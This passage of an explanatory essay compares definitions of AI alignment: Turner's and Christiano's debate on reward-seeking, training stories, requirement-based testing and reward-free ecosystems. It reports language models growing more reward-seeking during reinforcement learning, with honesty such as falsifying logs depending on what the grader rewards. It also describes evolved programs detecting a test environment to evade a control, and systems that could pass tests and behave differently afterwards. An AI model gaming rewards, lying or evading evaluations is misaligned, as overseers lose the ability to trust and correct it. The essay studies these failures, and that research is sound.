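In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. He criticises the strategy of writing an objective that captures what people want and then making an AI care about exactly that objective. He argues that both steps are extremely hard and that neither is necessary.

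Turner also thinks success would be dangerous. Suppose designers who want diamonds train an AI to care about the score a grader gives its plans. The AI has a reason to look for plans the grader overrates, whereas an AI that cared about diamonds would have no such reason. He adds that people, the only known beings with human-compatible values, didn't acquire those values by coming to care about their brains' reward signals.

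The only comparison left is between what the designers want a system to care about and what it actually cares about. This comparison doesn't involve a loss function, so it can apply to a system that learns by local rules, as long as the system has a learned goal.

### Whether training favours reward-seeking

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Turner's essay that gradient descent tends to find systems that get a lot of reward. He argued that once a system understands the world well, it will usually get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour reward-seeking over time, unless the reward matches the task perfectly. He also considered people weak evidence for Turner's view, because a lot goes on in human brains besides learning from reward.

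The presses on the tidying robot's first day illustrate his point. A robot that cared only about socks would have earned 16 of the 20, while one that cared about presses would also have got out of people's way and could have earned them all. A training method that compared the two would favor the second. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives another reason to expect reward-seeking: it is a simple goal and needs no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends.

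Turner replied that a system may be able to influence its own training. He imagined an agent that has always sought raspberries, which give a reward of 1 each, and can now get a blueberry, which gives 100. If the agent foresees that getting the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker, it may avoid it and keep collecting raspberries. Another reader answered that an agent able to foresee this would also foresee the reward of 100, and bet that an existing planning algorithm would go for the blueberry.

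Another critic, Chris van Merwijk, who helped introduce the terms inner and outer alignment, said that the paper introducing them had already made the basic point. In his view, people can call reward an objective without implying that the trained system pursues it. Byrnes preferred the weaker claim that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. That is enough to justify comparing goals directly, because a reward function can't define an agent's goal if it only sometimes becomes that goal.

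In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without building an explicit model of the world. A network trained by such a method can still learn to model the world and plan inside its weights, so the limit helps less than it might seem to.

Recent evidence supports Christiano, at least for language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on made-up articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded one style of code while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred a different style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the model follows the grader,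 the two copies will write in different styles, and the size of the difference measures how much it seeks reward.

This difference tended to grow over the course of reinforcement learning. It stayed small when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other. The researchers also tested whether models would break a promise or falsify a log to complete a task. A late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than an early version's did. To check the method, they applied it to a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. On one coding style, that model's average difference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

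These results don't show whether the models wanted reward for its own sake, because the definition of reward-seeking also covers seeking it as a means to something else. They do weaken premise 2 for language models. These models have read about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward they already have. Turner has since accepted this point, though he still doesn't expect reinforcement learning alone to turn models into pure reward maximisers.

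Christiano's argument doesn't apply to the tidying robot. Its learning rule never compares one behaviour with another, and the robot has no concept of the button, so it can't learn to want presses. This fits Turner's view that reward need not become the goal. But in Turner's own example, someone trains a robot by pressing a button when it puts trash in a can, and he expects it to learn to put trash away. The tidying robot learned mostly to seek company, because it represented the nearby person as clearly as the sock and its rule strengthened both connections. By Turner's standard it is misaligned, because its designers want a tidy floor.

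The main weakness of comparing goals directly is that it requires an identifiable goal, and identifying one from behaviour requires further assumptions. The humanoid may have no learned goal, in which case it is neither aligned nor misaligned by this definition, even if it crawls into someone.

### Training stories

Evan Hubinger, who led the paper that introduced inner and outer alignment, later proposed judging the whole plan for training a system. His *training stories*, which Turner's essay on the pair quotes with approval, have two main parts. The *training goal* is "a mechanistic description of the model you hope to train", meaning an account of how it would work internally. The *training rationale* explains why training would produce that model rather than another.

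Inner and outer alignment are a special case of training stories, in which the training goal is a model that optimises its loss or reward function. In Hubinger's later definitions, outer alignment means finding a function such that a model that optimised it would be desirable, and inner alignment means constructing a training rationale that results in a model that optimises that function. Training stories allow other goals, so designers can also write one for a local rule.

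For the tidying robot, the training goal might be a sock weight above 0.8 and a person weight below 0.2. People will press the button when a sock reaches the basket, which will strengthen the sock connection. But someone is also nearby at every press, so this rationale doesn't explain why the robot would learn those weights and not others.

When the button is on a phone app and someone is nearby for only five of each day's twenty presses, the weights look promising on the first evening. But any weight reaches its cap after 25 presses with its feature present. The sock weight reaches its cap on the second day and the person weight on the fifth, after which the robot is equally drawn to socks and people. For a system that never stops learning, the rationale has to cover later learning as well as the first day's training.

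A better plan would combine the Rescorla–Wagner rule with the ten extra episodes without a press, which together meet the training goal. This works because a press reliably follows only when there is a sock, and it holds as long as people keep pressing the button in the same pattern.

Der and Martius explained why the humanoid crawls forwards only after they had seen it crawl. Their six-legged robot comes closer to having a training story, because they chose its four negative numbers to produce a particular relation between the legs. Nobody could write a sound rationale for expecting the humanoid to avoid people, because its only sensors measure its own joint angles.

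A training story is an argument rather than a test, so it can be persuasive and wrong. Local rules make this worse if nobody can predict the behaviour without running the system, as Birrell and colleagues suspect of the humanoid's rule. But designers can check a story about mechanisms along the way by testing its predictions, such as what the robot's weights should be each evening. If the predictions fail, the designers know that their rationale is wrong before they rely on the robot.

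### Judging behaviour against many requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, define alignment by what a system does, without reference to its goal. They break the designers' intention into many separate requirements. Each has a loss function $\ell$ that scores one kind of failure, a range of situations $\mathcal{D}$ and a threshold $\tau$. A system $h$ meets the requirement if its average loss over those situations is no higher than the threshold. A further distribution $\mathcal{T}$ covers all the requirements that matter and gives more probability to the important ones. The aim is to make

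$$\mathbb{P}_{(\ell,\mathcal{D},\tau)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\,\Big]$$

as small as possible. In words, this is the chance that the system fails a randomly chosen requirement, which may be one that nobody used in training.

The main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Suppose model A predicts ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better than model B, but handles rare hazards much worse. Because hazards are rare, model A can have the better average score and still be far more dangerous. With separate requirements for each, doing extra well on wide roads can't make up for failing on hazards. Designers also find it easier to write many specific requirements than one formula for everything they want.

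The simplest guarantee comes from a pass-or-fail test. The testers draw requirements at random, try the system in fresh situations for each one, and accept it only if it passes them all. Suppose they want to catch any system that misses more than 5% of requirements by more than 0.1, on losses that run from 0 to 1. By the paper's formulas, they need 120 requirements with 35 situations each, or 4,200 trials. If the system misses a requirement by that much, 35 trials have at least an even chance of detecting the failure. Each randomly drawn requirement therefore has at least a 2.5% chance of exposing a bad system, and such a system has at most a $0.975^{120}$, or about 4.8%, chance of passing all 120.

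The proof doesn't depend on how the system learned, so it covers local learning rules as well as gradient descent. It assumes that the testers draw the requirements and situations independently, and that the system was fixed before testing. If the designers use the results to improve the system, they need new tests. A good system can also fail by chance if its true loss is right at a threshold.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also measure a *mis-alignment gap*. This is the average squared amount by which a system exceeds its thresholds across all requirements, minus the same average for the requirements used in training. A large gap means the training results made the system look better than it is. A small gap doesn't show that the system meets its requirements, because a system that fails its training requirements as badly as all the others has a gap of zero.

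Only their training method needs objectives. It trains a model on a weighted average of the losses, gives more weight to the requirements the model fails, and repeats. The final system picks at random among the models from all the rounds. The proof that it meets the training requirements assumes that a single model could meet all of them by some margin. It also assumes that the learner gets close to the lowest possible loss for any weights, which an ordinary local rule isn't guaranteed to do. The proof doesn't cover requirements outside training.

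Suppose each requirement for the tidying robot is to put away 90% of the socks in a particular room within an hour, and half of the rooms have people in them. If the robot goes to people whenever it can, it fails about half the requirements. We can see this without working out the robot's goal.

However, the robot isn't fixed, because anyone who presses the button during a trial changes it. Designers could save its weights and restore them before each trial. The fixed system is then the robot with its saved weights and learning rule, and the guarantee covers only the length of one trial. The robot with the phone app could pass every test on its first evening and be equally drawn to people and socks by the fifth day.

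The humanoid is easy to reset because it is a simulation with no randomness. It could pass a requirement to move forward across a flat floor once its crawl is steady, but it would fail if it had to do so within its first minute, before it has settled into a crawl. It would also fail most requirements about avoiding people.

The definition is only as good as the distribution of requirements. A thousand near-duplicate requirements may leave out something important, and no test will reveal a requirement that nobody included. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and look for missing ones, though the agent might miss the same things as the system under test. They leave open how to choose the right distribution. The guarantee also depends on the system facing the same situations in tests as in use, so a system that can recognise a test could pass and then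 behave differently.

### Whether a system without a reward can game anything

Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, argues that removing the reward function removes much of the problem. Zare proposes growing AI in an artificial ecosystem, and has not yet reported any experiments. Many small networks would live on a grid with data flowing across it, and each would predict the data that arrives next. At every step, a network's energy changes by

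$$\Delta E = \alpha\,C\,V - \beta K - \gamma.$$

Here $V$ is the amount of data the network processes, $C$ measures how compactly and accurately it represents the data, $K$ is the amount of computation it uses, and $\gamma$ is the fixed amount of energy it uses to stay alive. The researcher sets $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. A network dies when its energy runs out, and a network with plenty of energy can produce a slightly altered copy of itself. Each network's connections follow a three-factor rule with decay, and the gating signal is the network's latest energy gain or loss before subtracting $\gamma$.

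Zare reasons that reward hacking exploits a gap between what designers measure and what they want, and that the energy equation has no such gap because it doesn't refer to anything people want. The networks also can't learn to flatter people, because no person evaluates them. Deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training while pursuing another goal, is unlikely because there is no training objective for a goal to diverge from. Zare leaves open whether complex networks could eventually develop goals other than staying alive.

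But Zare concedes that the energy equation is a designed selection criterion, and that formally "it plays the role that a fitness function plays" in other evolutionary systems. The difference, in Zare's view, is that it works like gravity and not like a teacher marking an exam. The comparison is hard to maintain, because the paper also describes safeguards against networks "gaming" the equation. One part of $C$ is the size of the input divided by the number of active units in the network, which Zare describes as a "computable proxy" for true compression. The full formula is

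$$C = \frac{\text{size of input}}{\text{number of active units}} \times e^{-\text{error}}.$$

For an input of 100 numbers, a network with 20 active units and a prediction error of 0.1 has a $C$ of about 4.5. A network with one active unit and an error of 1 has a $C$ of about 36.8, so it gains far more energy despite predicting much worse. Zare's remedy is to require more energy to stay alive than such a network can gain. In this example, the better predictor wouldn't gain enough energy to survive either if both processed the same amount of data. The designer clearly wants good predictions, but the equation doesn't always reward them, so there is still a gap between the designer's goal and what the system rewards, which was supposed to be absent.

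Selection without a written score can also produce results its designers tried to prevent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects dozens of unexpected results from evolutionary experiments. In one, Charles Ofria studied computer programs that copied themselves, so the fastest copiers spread. To stop them from getting faster, he paused the system after each mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent.

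Copying rates stayed constant at first, then rose because the programs had evolved to recognise the test environment's fixed inputs and stop copying during the test. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Some programs got round this by performing the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so they sometimes appeared slow during the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the normal environment and deleting any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

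Zare could fairly reply that Ofria's test was a human evaluation, which the proposed ecosystem would not have. But anyone who wants to use the networks it produces will have to test them and choose which to keep. Those choices depend on what people want, so they reintroduce the gap between what people measure and what they want.

Another case in the same collection involved networks in which gating signals changed the connections during the networks' lifetimes. The researchers wanted the networks to learn which foods were poisonous, and selected those that ate the right ones. But edible and poisonous items always alternated, so some networks evolved to ignore the food almost completely and do the opposite of what had last earned a reward, which was right every time. These networks gamed the specification, because they met the researchers' criterion without learning which foods were poisonous.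 Randomising the order fixed the problem.

The tidying robot learned to follow people, which was not what its designers wanted. This wasn't gaming, because no score specified what the robot was supposed to achieve. Zare compares the networks to a river, which doesn't "hack" the land it flows through, though a river can still flood a town. Likewise, a system without a specification cannot, by definition, game one, but it can still behave badly.

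Zare accepts that the proposal gives up direct control and doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. Instead of stating a goal, the researcher would design an environment where harmful behaviour takes too much energy to last. But the researcher would first have to decide which behaviour counts as harmful and find a way to make it take that much energy, which is another form of specification.

The tidying robot doesn't qualify for Zare's exemption, because a person evaluates it with a button. If its designers replaced the button with a signal that was positive whenever its battery was charging, no one would be evaluating the robot, and it would learn to seek its charger instead of picking up socks. The humanoid does qualify, since it has no reward and nobody judges it, but it could still crawl into someone.

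The table sets out what each approach requires and what it implies for the two test cases.

| Approach | What it requires | Tidying robot after one day | Crawling humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner and outer alignment, moved inside the system | A reward signal and a learned value function | Outer alignment is imperfect; inner alignment doesn't apply | Neither applies |
| Comparing the learned goal with the designers' purpose | A learned goal that someone can identify | Misaligned, because it seeks people more than socks | No verdict unless it has a learned goal |
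| Training story | A description of the desired system and a reason why training would produce it | The obvious story fails, because someone is nearby at every press | An explanation of crawling after the fact, and no sound story for avoiding people |
| Many requirements | A representative set of requirements and a system that testers can hold fixed or reset | Fails when people are present | Can pass for crawling; fails for avoiding people |
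| No reward, so nothing to game | No stated goal and no human evaluation | Doesn't qualify, because a person presses the button | Nothing to game, but it may still bump into people |
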